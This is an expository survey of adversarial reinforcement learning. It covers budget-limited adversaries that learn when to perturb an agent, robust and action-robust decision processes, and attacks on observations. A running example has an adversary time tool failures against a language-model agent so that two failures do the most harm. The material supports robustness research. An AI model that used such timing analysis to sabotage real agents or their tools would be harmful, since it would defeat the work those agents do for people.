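# Budget-limited adversaries that learn when to perturb a reinforcement-learning agent

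## The agent, the adversary and the budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earn it a numerical reward. An agent that does well in training can do badly when conditions change, such as when a sensor drifts, a road is wet or a web service stops responding. Researchers therefore sometimes add a second program, the adversary, which disturbs the agent on purpose. They use it to find situations where the agent fails, or to train the agent to handle the disturbances.

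Some adversaries are allowed to disturb the agent at every step, as long as each disturbance is small. A budget-limited adversary can act at only a few steps of a run, or it incurs a penalty each time it acts, so it has to learn when to act.

### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then draws the next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ and gives the reward $r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state.

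For example, a language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools such as a file reader, a code runner or a database. The state is the whole exchange so far and the contents of the files and databases. An action is the next tool call, and the transition includes the tool's reply and any changes the call made. The reward might be 1 at the end if the finished work passes a check, and 0 otherwise.

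A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions, $L$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect if it starts from there. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

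$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to. For the tool-calling agent with $\gamma=1$, the value is the probability that the run will succeed from that state. This makes harm easy to measure. If a tool failure lowers the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.3, the harm is 0.5.

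### The game

Adding an adversary turns the decision process into a two-player zero-sum stochastic game, a model that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Both players influence what happens at each step, and whatever the agent gains the adversary loses. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, survey methods that train an agent this way. With $\xi$ for the adversary's policy, the problem in its plainest form is

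$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\right].$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest return against an adversary that tries to minimise that return. If the agent's policy is fixed, only the adversary's minimisation remains, and the agent becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is the negative of the agent's, so standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can train it.

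A perturbation, one disturbance at one step, can enter at three places, which Schott and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car. A perturbation of the action changes what the agent does after it has decided; for example, the agent steers by an angle $\alpha$ but the car turns by $\alpha+\epsilon$. A perturbation of the observation changes what the agent sees but not the world itself, so it does harm only if it changes the agent's decision. A perturbation of the environment's response changes what follows from the action, for instance by altering the speed of the surrounding cars. A tool failure (a call that returns an error, nothing, or a wrong result) usually belongs with the environment's response, but a database that stores a record and then reports an error has disturbed only the observation.

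The adversary needs a limit. Schott and colleagues note that if the set of permitted perturbations is extremely large, the agent has to do equally well in every possible environment, and its policy eventually gives every action the same probability. The form of the limit determines what kind of problem the adversary has to solve.

### Three limits that share a name

Researchers use the word "budget" for limits that work quite differently.

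A magnitude limit caps the size of each single perturbation and puts no cap on how many there are. For an observation $x_t$ and its perturbed version $x'_t$ the condition is

$$\lVert x'_t-x_t\rVert_p\le\epsilon\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

where the double bars measure distance. Schott and colleagues call this a "perturbation budget", and *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) uses "attack budget" for the same $\epsilon$. An adversary that has only this limit is an always-on adversary.

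A count budget caps the number of perturbed steps. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it with a switch $b_t$ that is 1 if the adversary perturbs step $t$ and 0 if it does not:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t\le\Gamma,\qquad b_t\in\{0,1\},$$

with $\Gamma$ much smaller than the length of the episode. The perturbations that the adversary still has at a given step are its remaining budget.

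An activation cost replaces the hard cap with a price. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, charge the adversary an amount $c>0$ for every fault it causes. In the notation used above, the adversary maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(r_t+c\,b_t\right)\right].$$

Only the adversary's objective includes the penalty for perturbing the agent, so the two payoffs no longer sum exactly to zero. Mguni and colleagues therefore describe their game as nonzero-sum.

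*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) also uses the word "budget", but differently: its budget $B$ caps the combined size of a planned sequence of perturbations. This cap falls between a magnitude limit and a count budget, because a large perturbation now leaves less for later, but the adversary can also spread small perturbations over many steps. Since the meaning of "budget" varies in this literature, readers have to check the formula before comparing results.

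### Forty calls, two failures

Suppose a language-model agent fixes a bug in a program, and that a run takes 40 tool calls: 36 that read files, 3 that run tests and 1 that writes the corrected file. Without interference the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. A failed read costs it half a percentage point, since it can usually read the file again. A test run with a wrong result costs 10 points. A write that reports success and saves nothing costs 40. To keep the arithmetic simple, let these losses add up. (The numbers are invented.)

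A magnitude limit might let the adversary alter up to five characters in every reply. The adversary must decide what to alter in each of the 40 replies, but it doesn't have to decide when to use its alterations, because altering the reply to call 3 doesn't reduce how much it can alter at call 30. It may leave a reply alone if no alteration would hurt the agent, but doing so doesn't let it alter more later.

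The adversary can now make at most two calls fail. Making two reads fail at the start lowers the success rate by one point and uses up the budget for the rest of the run. Making the write and one test run fail lowers it by 50 points. The adversary should therefore use a failure only when it would do more harm now than it could do later. The harm it could do later shrinks as the run nears its end. At call 40 a saved failure is worth nothing, so even a read is worth disrupting. When the model of the task is known, the value of saving a failure can be calculated exactly at each step by working backward from the last one.

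An activation cost $c$ fixes the penalty for each fault in advance but not the number of faults. At $c=0.002$ the adversary spoils all 40 calls. At $c=0.05$, which is five percentage points of success, it spoils only the write and the three test runs. At $c=0.2$ it spoils only the write, and at $c=0.5$ it spoils nothing. Mguni and colleagues describe the same behaviour in general terms: a larger cost confines the faults to the states where they do most harm, and as $c$ approaches zero the adversary gains from faults in every state. An experimenter who wants about two faults per run therefore has to find the right $c$ by trial and error, and find it again when the agent changes.

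The example also shows how to measure the effect of timing. There are 780 ways to choose two calls out of 40. An adversary that picks one of these pairs at random hits the write in 5% of runs and lowers the success rate by 4.4 points on average, compared with 50 points for the best pair. This adversary is the random-timing baseline, which uses the same kind and number of perturbations but places them at randomly chosen steps. Without that comparison, a fall in the success rate could be due to the failures themselves rather than their timing.

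Real losses rarely add up this simply. If the agent repeats every failed call once, a single failure may do no harm while two in a row end the run, so the effect of one failure depends on where the other falls. Lin and colleagues point out that an adversary that can choose whether to perturb each of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible patterns, which is more than a trillion for 40 calls. Allowing at most two failures reduces this to 821, including the patterns with one failure or none. Trying them all is feasible for a single task but impractical for every task in a training set.

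### Schedules and timing policies

Each of those 821 patterns is a fixed schedule, a list of step numbers chosen before the episode begins, such as "fail calls 12 and 31". A timing policy instead decides at every step whether to perturb or wait, based on what has happened so far and the remaining budget.

The difference matters because episodes vary. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write its file at any call from 11 to 30. A schedule with both its failures in that range catches the write in one run out of ten, while a timing policy that recognises the write catches it every time. If the agent and its tools behaved identically in every run, a schedule could do just as well, since watching would reveal nothing new. How much a timing policy can gain over the best schedule therefore depends on how unpredictable the episodes are and whether the decisive moments look different from the others.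 They do in the video game Pong, where Lin and colleagues observe that a perturbation has no consequence while the ball is far from the agent's paddle but can make the agent miss when the ball is close.

What the adversary can see before it acts also matters. Grand-Clément distinguishes adversaries that choose after seeing both the current state and the agent's action, those that see only the state, and those that choose before seeing either. An adversary that makes tools fail is in the first group, which has the most information, because it can read the agent's call before deciding whether to make it fail. One that perturbs observations must act before the agent chooses an action, so it has to judge from the state alone whether the moment is worth perturbing.

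Grand-Clément's notes also help explain why a count budget needs special treatment. In the classical theory, the adversary commits to a set of transition probabilities before play. This gives it a rule for each state, which is much more flexible than a list of step numbers. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, it gains nothing by revising its choices during the episode, provided the agent's policy depends only on the current state. Under a count budget, the choices are no longer separate, because a perturbation in one state leaves fewer for the others. The adversary now has to know how much of its budget is left, and the usual solution is to include the remaining budget in the state.

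An adversary that observes the agent can still use its budget poorly. *ACReL* (2021) describes episodes in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, while an adversary with a limited total budget changes the probability that the agent moves in each direction. In one episode, the adversary used its whole budget at the start, failed to push the agent into the lava, and could not interfere again. In another, it used much of its budget early but saved some for a final attempt when the agent had to pass close to the lava.

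### Testing an agent and training one

Lin and colleagues ran their adversary against agents that had already learned to play Atari games. This kind of test keeps the agent's policy fixed and measures how far the return falls and when the agent is weakest. The experimenter wants a strong adversary here, because a weak one makes the agent look safer than it is.

In adversarial training, both policies learn. The adversary perturbs the agent, the agent adjusts its policy to recover the lost return, and the adversary adjusts in turn. At the end, the experimenter discards the adversary and keeps the agent. Mguni and colleagues, who use an adversary for this purpose, argue that constant worst-case opposition makes agents too cautious and hurts their performance, so they penalize the adversary for causing faults. Timing is also harder in training than in a test, because the agent's weak moments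 change as it learns. Once the agent has learned to handle them, a timing policy fitted to the earlier version may perturb the wrong steps.

The term "training-time attack" can also mislead. In *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lei and Zhu, 2022), it means that an intruder falsifies the rewards a learning agent receives so that the agent ends up with a bad policy. An adversary in robust training also makes the agent's task harder while it learns, but the experimenter puts it there to produce a better agent.

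## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning and action-robust decision processes

A controller that learned to move a robot in simulation can fail on the real machine if the floor is more slippery or the robot heavier than the simulator assumed. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed treating every such difference as an extra force on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. An adversary searches for the most damaging forces, so nobody has to list all the ways the world may differ from the simulator. An agent that copes with those forces should also cope with a changed floor. This adversary is always on, so it does not learn when to act, but the difficulties researchers later found with it can affect any adversary that trains alongside an agent.

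### Forces on simulated robots

At each step the agent and the adversary both see the state $s_t$. The agent picks its action $a_t$, the adversary picks a force $\bar a_t$, and the next state depends on both. The objective is the zero-sum one set out above: the agent maximises its expected return and the adversary minimises it. An exact solution would require solving a game at every state, which is far too slow when states and actions are continuous. Pinto and colleagues alternate instead:

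1. Give both policies random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both policies active and update the agent from its own actions and rewards. Do this a fixed number of times.
3. Freeze the agent. Run new batches and update the adversary in the same way.
4. Go back to step 2 and continue until the policies settle.

Pinto and colleagues updated the policies with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in each update.

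They tested the method on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In InvertedPendulum, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the adversary pushes the middle of the pole. The other tasks reward a simulated body for moving forward. The adversary pushes the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner), the centre of Swimmer, the single foot of Hopper and both feet of Walker2d. The experimenter chooses these points, so the design uses some knowledge of where each body is weak. The adversary is limited only in the size of the force it applies.

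For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies from different random seeds and compared them with plain TRPO. With no disturbance at test time, adversarial training gave a higher mean return on all four movement tasks, while both methods solved the pendulum. The best single policies differed less. Adversarial training's best policy scored higher on HalfCheetah (5444 against 5093) and Walker2d (5854 against 5418) but slightly lower on Swimmer (354 against 358) and Hopper (3590 against 3614). On those last two tasks, adversarial training improved the mean because fewer seeds ended with a poor policy.

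Pinto and colleagues then tested robustness by freezing each agent and training a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained agents held up better, as expected, since they had practised against similar opponents. The tests without an adversary were more telling. In these, the researchers changed the mass of the pendulum or the robot's torso, then the friction, then both together. The plain TRPO agents lost much of their return when friction moved away from its training value. The adversarially trained agents lost less, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they scored higher than the plain agents for most combinations of mass and friction.

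The adversary's forces made physical sense. When the cart stood still and the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. The adversary therefore adapted its force to the current state, but because it could push at every step, it had no reason to save a push for later.

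Plain TRPO amounts to training against an adversary of zero strength, so these experiments show that learned forces are better than none, but not that they are better than random ones. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, made a similar comparison for a small simulated aircraft that has to follow a path. Their adversary altered the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, and the resulting controller was more robust than one trained on random errors in the same model. They also capped how much each coefficient could change between steps. This cap requires a little planning, since the adversary must start early to reach a large perturbation at the right moment, but it doesn't limit the number of perturbed steps.

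### Replaced actions and blended actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) makes the idea more precise. Its adversary interferes with the agent's action in one of two ways, rather than applying forces of its own, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the interference.

In the replacement model, which they call the Probabilistic Action Robust MDP, the agent chooses an action, and with probability $\alpha$ the environment carries out the adversary's action instead:

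$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\xi(a\mid s).$$

In the blending model, the Noisy Action Robust MDP, the environment always carries out a weighted average of the two actions:

$$a^{\text{exec}}_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,\bar a_t,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad \bar a_t\sim\xi(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to someone suddenly shoving the robot, and blending to a constant interfering force such as extra weight.

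Blending perturbs every step, and $\alpha$ caps how far each executed action can be from the intended one. That is a magnitude limit. Replacement looks more like a budget because most steps go undisturbed. However, $\alpha$ fixes only how often perturbations occur, and chance decides when. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Under optimal play by both sides, the replacement formula gives

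$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_{a}Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_{a}Q(s,a).$$

The adversary's only task is to solve the minimization on the right by finding the worst action in each state, in case the coin flip selects the adversary's action. The equation has no term for waiting. The adversary could avoid interfering by copying the agent's action, but that would not give it an extra chance to interfere later.

The invented example above, an agent with 40 tool calls, shows how much this differs from choosing when to perturb. Suppose the adversary can only make a call fail, and let $\alpha=0.05$. On average, two calls fail per run, and the success rate drops by 4.4 points, the same as in the random-timing baseline, whereas the best-timed pair of failures lowers it by 50 points. The only difference from that baseline is that the number of failures varies, with none in about 13% of runs and three or more in about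 32%.

The equation also explains why, as Tessler and colleagues prove, the agent in the replacement model always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state. The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second, so neither gains by being unpredictable. In the blending model both choices enter the same action, and the agent may need to randomise. Suppose the agent has to swerve around an obstacle and can pass on either side. The reward is $|a^{\text{exec}}|$, both players choose between $-1$ and $1$, and $\alpha=0.5$. If the agent always steers to $1$, the adversary answers $-1$ and the reward is 0, and the adversary can cancel any other fixed choice in the same way. If the agent tosses a coin between $1$ and $-1$, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does.

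In both models, the designer doesn't have to list the possible environments, because $\alpha$ defines the set implicitly. Tessler and colleagues show that in the replacement model, this set allows the adversary to choose separately in every state. When an adversary can choose this way, according to Grand-Clément's notes, it gains nothing by revising its choices during an episode.

For their experiments they adapted DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions. On Hopper they tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, with five seeds per setting, and tested the agents at body masses not used in training. The replacement model did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The blending model often did well too, but small changes in settings could alter its results drastically. With $\alpha=0.1$ both models beat plain DDPG on most of the other MuJoCo tasks, even without perturbations.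 On InvertedPendulum, however, the replacement model did worse than ordinary training, possibly because an adversary of that strength keeps the agent from ever balancing the pole.

In a further experiment, Tessler and colleagues let the agent gather its experience undisturbed while the learning rule still assumed an adversary. The blending model kept most of its benefit. The replacement model, whose disturbances are occasional and large, needed both that learning rule and actual interference during training.

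Tessler and colleagues come closest to addressing timing when they remark in their summary that $\alpha$ could depend on the state, but they don't pursue the idea. If the adversary could choose $\alpha(s)$ itself, subject to a cap on the total, it would have to decide when to perturb the agent.

### When alternating updates destabilise the system

Alternating updates may not converge. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested them on linear-quadratic systems, a standard model in control theory simple enough to analyse exactly. The next state is a linear function of the current state $x_t$, the agent's control $u_t$ and the adversary's disturbance $w_t$. The objective penalises the agent for large states and large controls, and the adversary for large disturbances.

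In their running example all quantities are single numbers. With $u_t=-Kx_t$ and $w_t=-Mx_t$, the system and the agent's cost at each step are

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15M)\,x_t,\qquad c_t=(1+K^2-2.0736\,M^2)\,x_t^2.$$

The agent adjusts $K$ to reduce the total cost, and the adversary adjusts $M$ to increase it. The system is stable if the coefficient of $x_t$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, because the state then decays to zero.

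With $K=-4.6$ and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the agent's controller is stable. It is not stable against the worst disturbance, however. If $K$ stays fixed while the adversary learns, raising $M$ increases the cost, and once $M$ passes about 2.47 the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without bound. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary moved $M$ directly into this unstable range, even with an extremely small step size.

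Training can still fail from a better starting point. With $K=-6.6$, the adversary has a finite best response, $M\approx-2.56$, and the system stays stable. But if the agent then learns against that frozen adversary for long enough, it destabilises the system. At this $M$, the adversary's penalty is about $13.6\,x_t^2$ per step, and because the game is zero-sum, the agent receives it as a reward. When $K$ is above roughly $-3.5$, this reward exceeds the agent's own costs, so the agent benefits from letting the state grow. An activation cost of the kind that Mguni and colleagues use avoids this problem because it appears only in the adversary's objective.

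Zhang and colleagues propose a double loop in which the adversary learns to convergence, the agent takes one small learning step, and the cycle repeats. They prove that if the first controller is stable against the worst disturbance, every later one is too, and the method reaches the optimum. The proof covers only linear systems, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The examples also differ in an important way from the robot experiments of Pinto and colleagues, which cap the adversary's force instead of penalizing it.

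In practice, work with neural networks has done the opposite. For the replacement model, Tessler and colleagues gave the agent ten updates for each adversary update, and giving the adversary more updates made the agent worse. They suggest that the agent may have had too few updates in the same training time. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the task. They argue that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it, and an adversary that becomes too strong for the agent can leave it less robust than before. They add a constraint meant to keep the system stable during training.

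### One adversary is too predictable

Even when training converges, the agent may have learned to beat only the adversary it trained against. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then falls over when the wind changes direction, and it may stumble when there is no wind.

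One experiment tested the agents' robustness by swapping adversaries between training runs. The adversary's output was added to the agent's action, as in the blending model, and was limited to a quarter of the agent's range. Each agent scored well against the adversary from its own run but very badly against adversaries from runs with other seeds, even though these had the same form and limit. The high return at the end of training was therefore weak evidence of robustness.

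To address this, they train the agent against a population of adversaries that start with different random weights. They draw one adversary at random for each episode and update it only on the episodes in which it took part. If the agent becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness. Agents trained against three adversaries remained robust under the same swaps.

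Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether this carried over to changed physics by training ten seeds per method and evaluating them on eight new combinations of friction. On Hopper, the average return was 472 with no adversary, 913 with one, 1598 with three and 1565 with five. On HalfCheetah, it was 5592, 5664, 6046 and 6406. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the number of adversaries made little difference: 3206 with one, 3272 with three and 3203 with five. In separate tests that varied mass and friction together, Hopper agents trained with one adversary did slightly worse than those trained with none (1094 against 1182).

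That last result conflicts with what Pinto and colleagues found on the same kind of robot. Vinitsky and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary succeeded because its designers had chosen the points where it could push. They also say they have no good theory of why populations of adversaries help. Several adversaries may approximate one that randomises, or a larger number may just raise the odds that one of them is strong. On Hopper, robustness peaked at three adversaries, perhaps because they share a fixed amount of training, so each learns less.

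This work does not address timing, but the same weakness could arise there. An agent trained against a single timing policy that always perturbs it at the same recognisable moment would learn to be careful only at that moment.

### The price in ordinary performance

An agent trained for the worst case at every step may no longer perform its task well. The clearest recent figures come from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which compares four ways of training an agent with TD3, a successor to DDPG: without disturbance, with random noise on the actions, with the models of Tessler and colleagues, and with a new method, OA-TD3. Each cell below gives the average return without perturbations, then under the strongest attack tested. For the Tessler models, the table shows the better of the two scores.

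| Task | Plain TD3 | Random noise | Tessler models | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the Tessler models lost about 85% of the ordinary return without becoming more robust. Models trained with random noise, which needs no adversary, did far better on those two tasks and about equally well under attack on the other two. These results come from a competing group's version of the method, and Tessler and colleagues had reported gains on most tasks, so part of the gap may be due to tuning. The results still give reason to doubt that training with a learned adversary necessarily works better than training with noise.

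OA-TD3 trains no separate adversary. The agent's learning algorithm already includes a critic, a network that estimates the return from each action. Nie and colleagues add a second critic that assumes the worst permitted shift $\delta$ at every future step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\right].$$

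The agent then improves a weighted mix of the ordinary estimate and this pessimistic one, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. When the two estimates would change the policy in opposing directions, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each update. This approach avoids the instability of training two learners against each other, and the agent collects its experience without being perturbed.

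OA-TD3 has the highest average in every cell, over at least ten seeds. Under the strongest attack, its lead is clear on Ant but small on Walker2d, where the error ranges overlap (1172 ± 317 against 1070 ± 229). That attack also relies on a pessimistic critic of the same kind, though Nie and colleagues trained a new one for each agent they tested. The minimum in the formula applies at every step, so this adversary is also always on and has a magnitude limit, although it is not a separate network.

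### Attacks that leave part of the return within reach

Another answer to excessive caution is to weaken the adversary where the agent could not recover. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. In open country, the agent can still find its way when an adversary disturbs it heavily, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but if there isn't, it learns nothing from a full-strength attack on the bridge. A third answer is a learned switch that penalizes the adversary for each fault.

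They therefore limit how much each attack may cost. For a state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q^{\text{free}}$ be the best return possible without attacks, $Q^{\text{worst}}$ the best return possible against the strongest permitted adversary, and $Q^{\xi}$ the best return possible against adversary $\xi$. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left(Q^{\text{free}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right).$$

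This $\alpha$ is the share of the return gap that must stay within the agent's reach, so a larger value means a weaker adversary, whereas in the action-robust models $\alpha$ is the adversary's share of control and a larger value means a stronger one. If the agent could achieve a return of 100 undisturbed and 20 against the strongest adversary, $\alpha=0.6$ guarantees that a return of 68 remains possible.

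The value of $\alpha$ also controls how cautious the agent is. Roughly, the agent should switch to a safer action when the gain in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in ordinary conditions. To justify losing one point in ordinary conditions, the worst-case gain must be about 0.43 points at $\alpha=0.3$ and 1.5 points at $\alpha=0.6$. In a small grid world with one goal and many fatal squares, an agent using the standard robust method was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while an agent with $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal.

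These best returns are not known for a neural-network agent, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. A critic learns to predict the return that a slightly older copy of the agent would get under an attack of each size. At every step, the algorithm checks 40 candidate sizes and finds the largest that keeps the estimated return above the floor. It then draws the actual size at random around that scale, so that the critic also trains on weaker and stronger attacks. An existing method supplies the direction of the attack.

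The experiments use HalfCheetah, with three seeds per setting, and perturb observations, which the next section covers. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust only near that size. Drawing the size at random during training gave broader protection. The reward-preserving method with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than random sizes at every attack strength tested and kept more of the ordinary return. Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the environment's dynamics to future work, so it is unclear how the method would do against the forces and altered actions described above.

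The reward-preserving adversary adjusts its strength from moment to moment, which brings it closer than any other method here to choosing when to attack. But it perturbs the agent weakly on the bridge and strongly where the agent can recover, whereas an adversary with a count budget of two that wanted to do the most harm would save both perturbations for the bridge.

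## State-adversarial decision processes

An adversary can leave the robot, its actions and its surroundings alone and falsify only what the agent sees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the standard model of this case, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. (This is a different Zhang from the first author of the linear-system analysis above.)

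### False observations of an unchanged world

At each step, the adversary sees the environment's true state $s_t$ and picks an observation $\tilde s_t$ from a permitted set $B(s_t)$. The agent sees only $\tilde s_t$ and uses it to choose an action. The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state.

For a simulated robot, $B(s)$ usually contains every reading that differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$ in each component. It can also be a list of possible messages, such as a confirmation and an error message for a database that has just saved a record.

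Take an agent with a stationary policy, which here means that its action depends only on the current observation. Its value under the worst possible adversary obeys

$$V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right].$$

This equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation in that the adversary minimises over the observations it may show, and the policy reads $\tilde s$ while the transition and the reward still use $s$. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the solution, so in a small problem the equation gives the exact worst case.

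### Learning the worst adversary

As in the games above, fixing the agent's policy leaves the adversary with an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can handle. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, write out the resulting decision process. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false observations, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The transition probabilities combine the agent's reaction with the response of the environment:

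$$\hat P(s,\tilde s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

A large penalty for any observation outside $B(s)$ keeps the adversary within its limit. Under mild conditions, the adversary's decision process has an optimal stationary policy, so a single adversary without memory is the worst case for the agent from every state. In the neural-network version, the adversary outputs a shift, and the algorithm clips the shifted observation back into $B(s)$. This attack only requires running the agent, while many earlier attacks also needed the agent's gradients or the values it had computed.

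The learned adversary was much stronger than earlier attacks. On Ant with $\epsilon=0.15$, an agent trained with the standard algorithm PPO earned a reward of 5687 undisturbed and 5261 under random noise of the same maximum size. The strongest earlier attack reduced its reward to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872, meaning the robot walked backwards. All of these attacks perturb every step, so the differences come from how they alter the agent's observations, not from timing.

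Part of the weakness lies in the neural network, which may react sharply to a tiny change in its input. A grid world in the same paper shows that the policy itself can also be at fault. The agent there stores its policy in an exact table, which has no approximation error, and easily reaches its target when nobody interferes. When an adversary can report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, the agent repeatedly runs into a trap, because its policy takes a route on which being wrong by one cell is disastrous.

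### No policy is best from every start

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove that this guarantee can fail when an adversary controls the observations. There may be a randomised policy that no single deterministic policy can match in every state, and there may be no stationary policy, randomised or deterministic, that is best from every starting state.

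Their example has three states and two actions:

| True state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward 0, stay | reward 1, move on |
| 2 | reward 1, stay | reward 0, move on |
| 3 | reward 1, stay | reward 0, move on |

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 0 if it starts in state 1 and 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3. An agent that chooses each action by coin toss ignores what it sees, so the adversary can't affect it, and it gets 50 from every starting state.

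A policy that was best from every starting state would have to earn 100 from state 3 and at least 50 from state 1. The adversary may report state 1 when the true state is 3, so to guarantee 100 from state 3, the agent must take action 1 whenever state 1 is reported. But if the adversary reports state 1 truthfully, that action keeps the agent in state 1 forever with a reward of 0.

The 2020 paper left open whether an agent with memory could escape this problem. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, show in the same example that it can't. Suppose the agent repeatedly receives reports of state 1. To earn anything if it really is in state 1, it must eventually try action 2. Until then it takes only action 1, which leaves its state unchanged. But an adversary could produce the same reports while the agent is in state 3, where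 action 2 loses a reward.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove, however, that for any fixed starting distribution an equilibrium exists in policies with memory, so the agent does have a best worst-case policy for that distribution. The two policies above show why the distribution matters. If the agent starts in state 1 with probability $q$, always taking action 1 earns $100(1-q)$ on average, which is more than the 50 earned by flipping a coin only when $q$ is below one half.

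### Why memory still helps

If the adversary's policy is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process and must infer a hidden state from unreliable signals. This is harder than the agent's problem in the game Pinto and colleagues studied, where a fixed adversary leaves the agent with an ordinary decision process. One false reading may fit several true states, but the agent can rule some of them out by combining a series of readings with its own actions. For example, an agent that knew which cell it was in and then moved right can dismiss a reading that places it three cells to the left.

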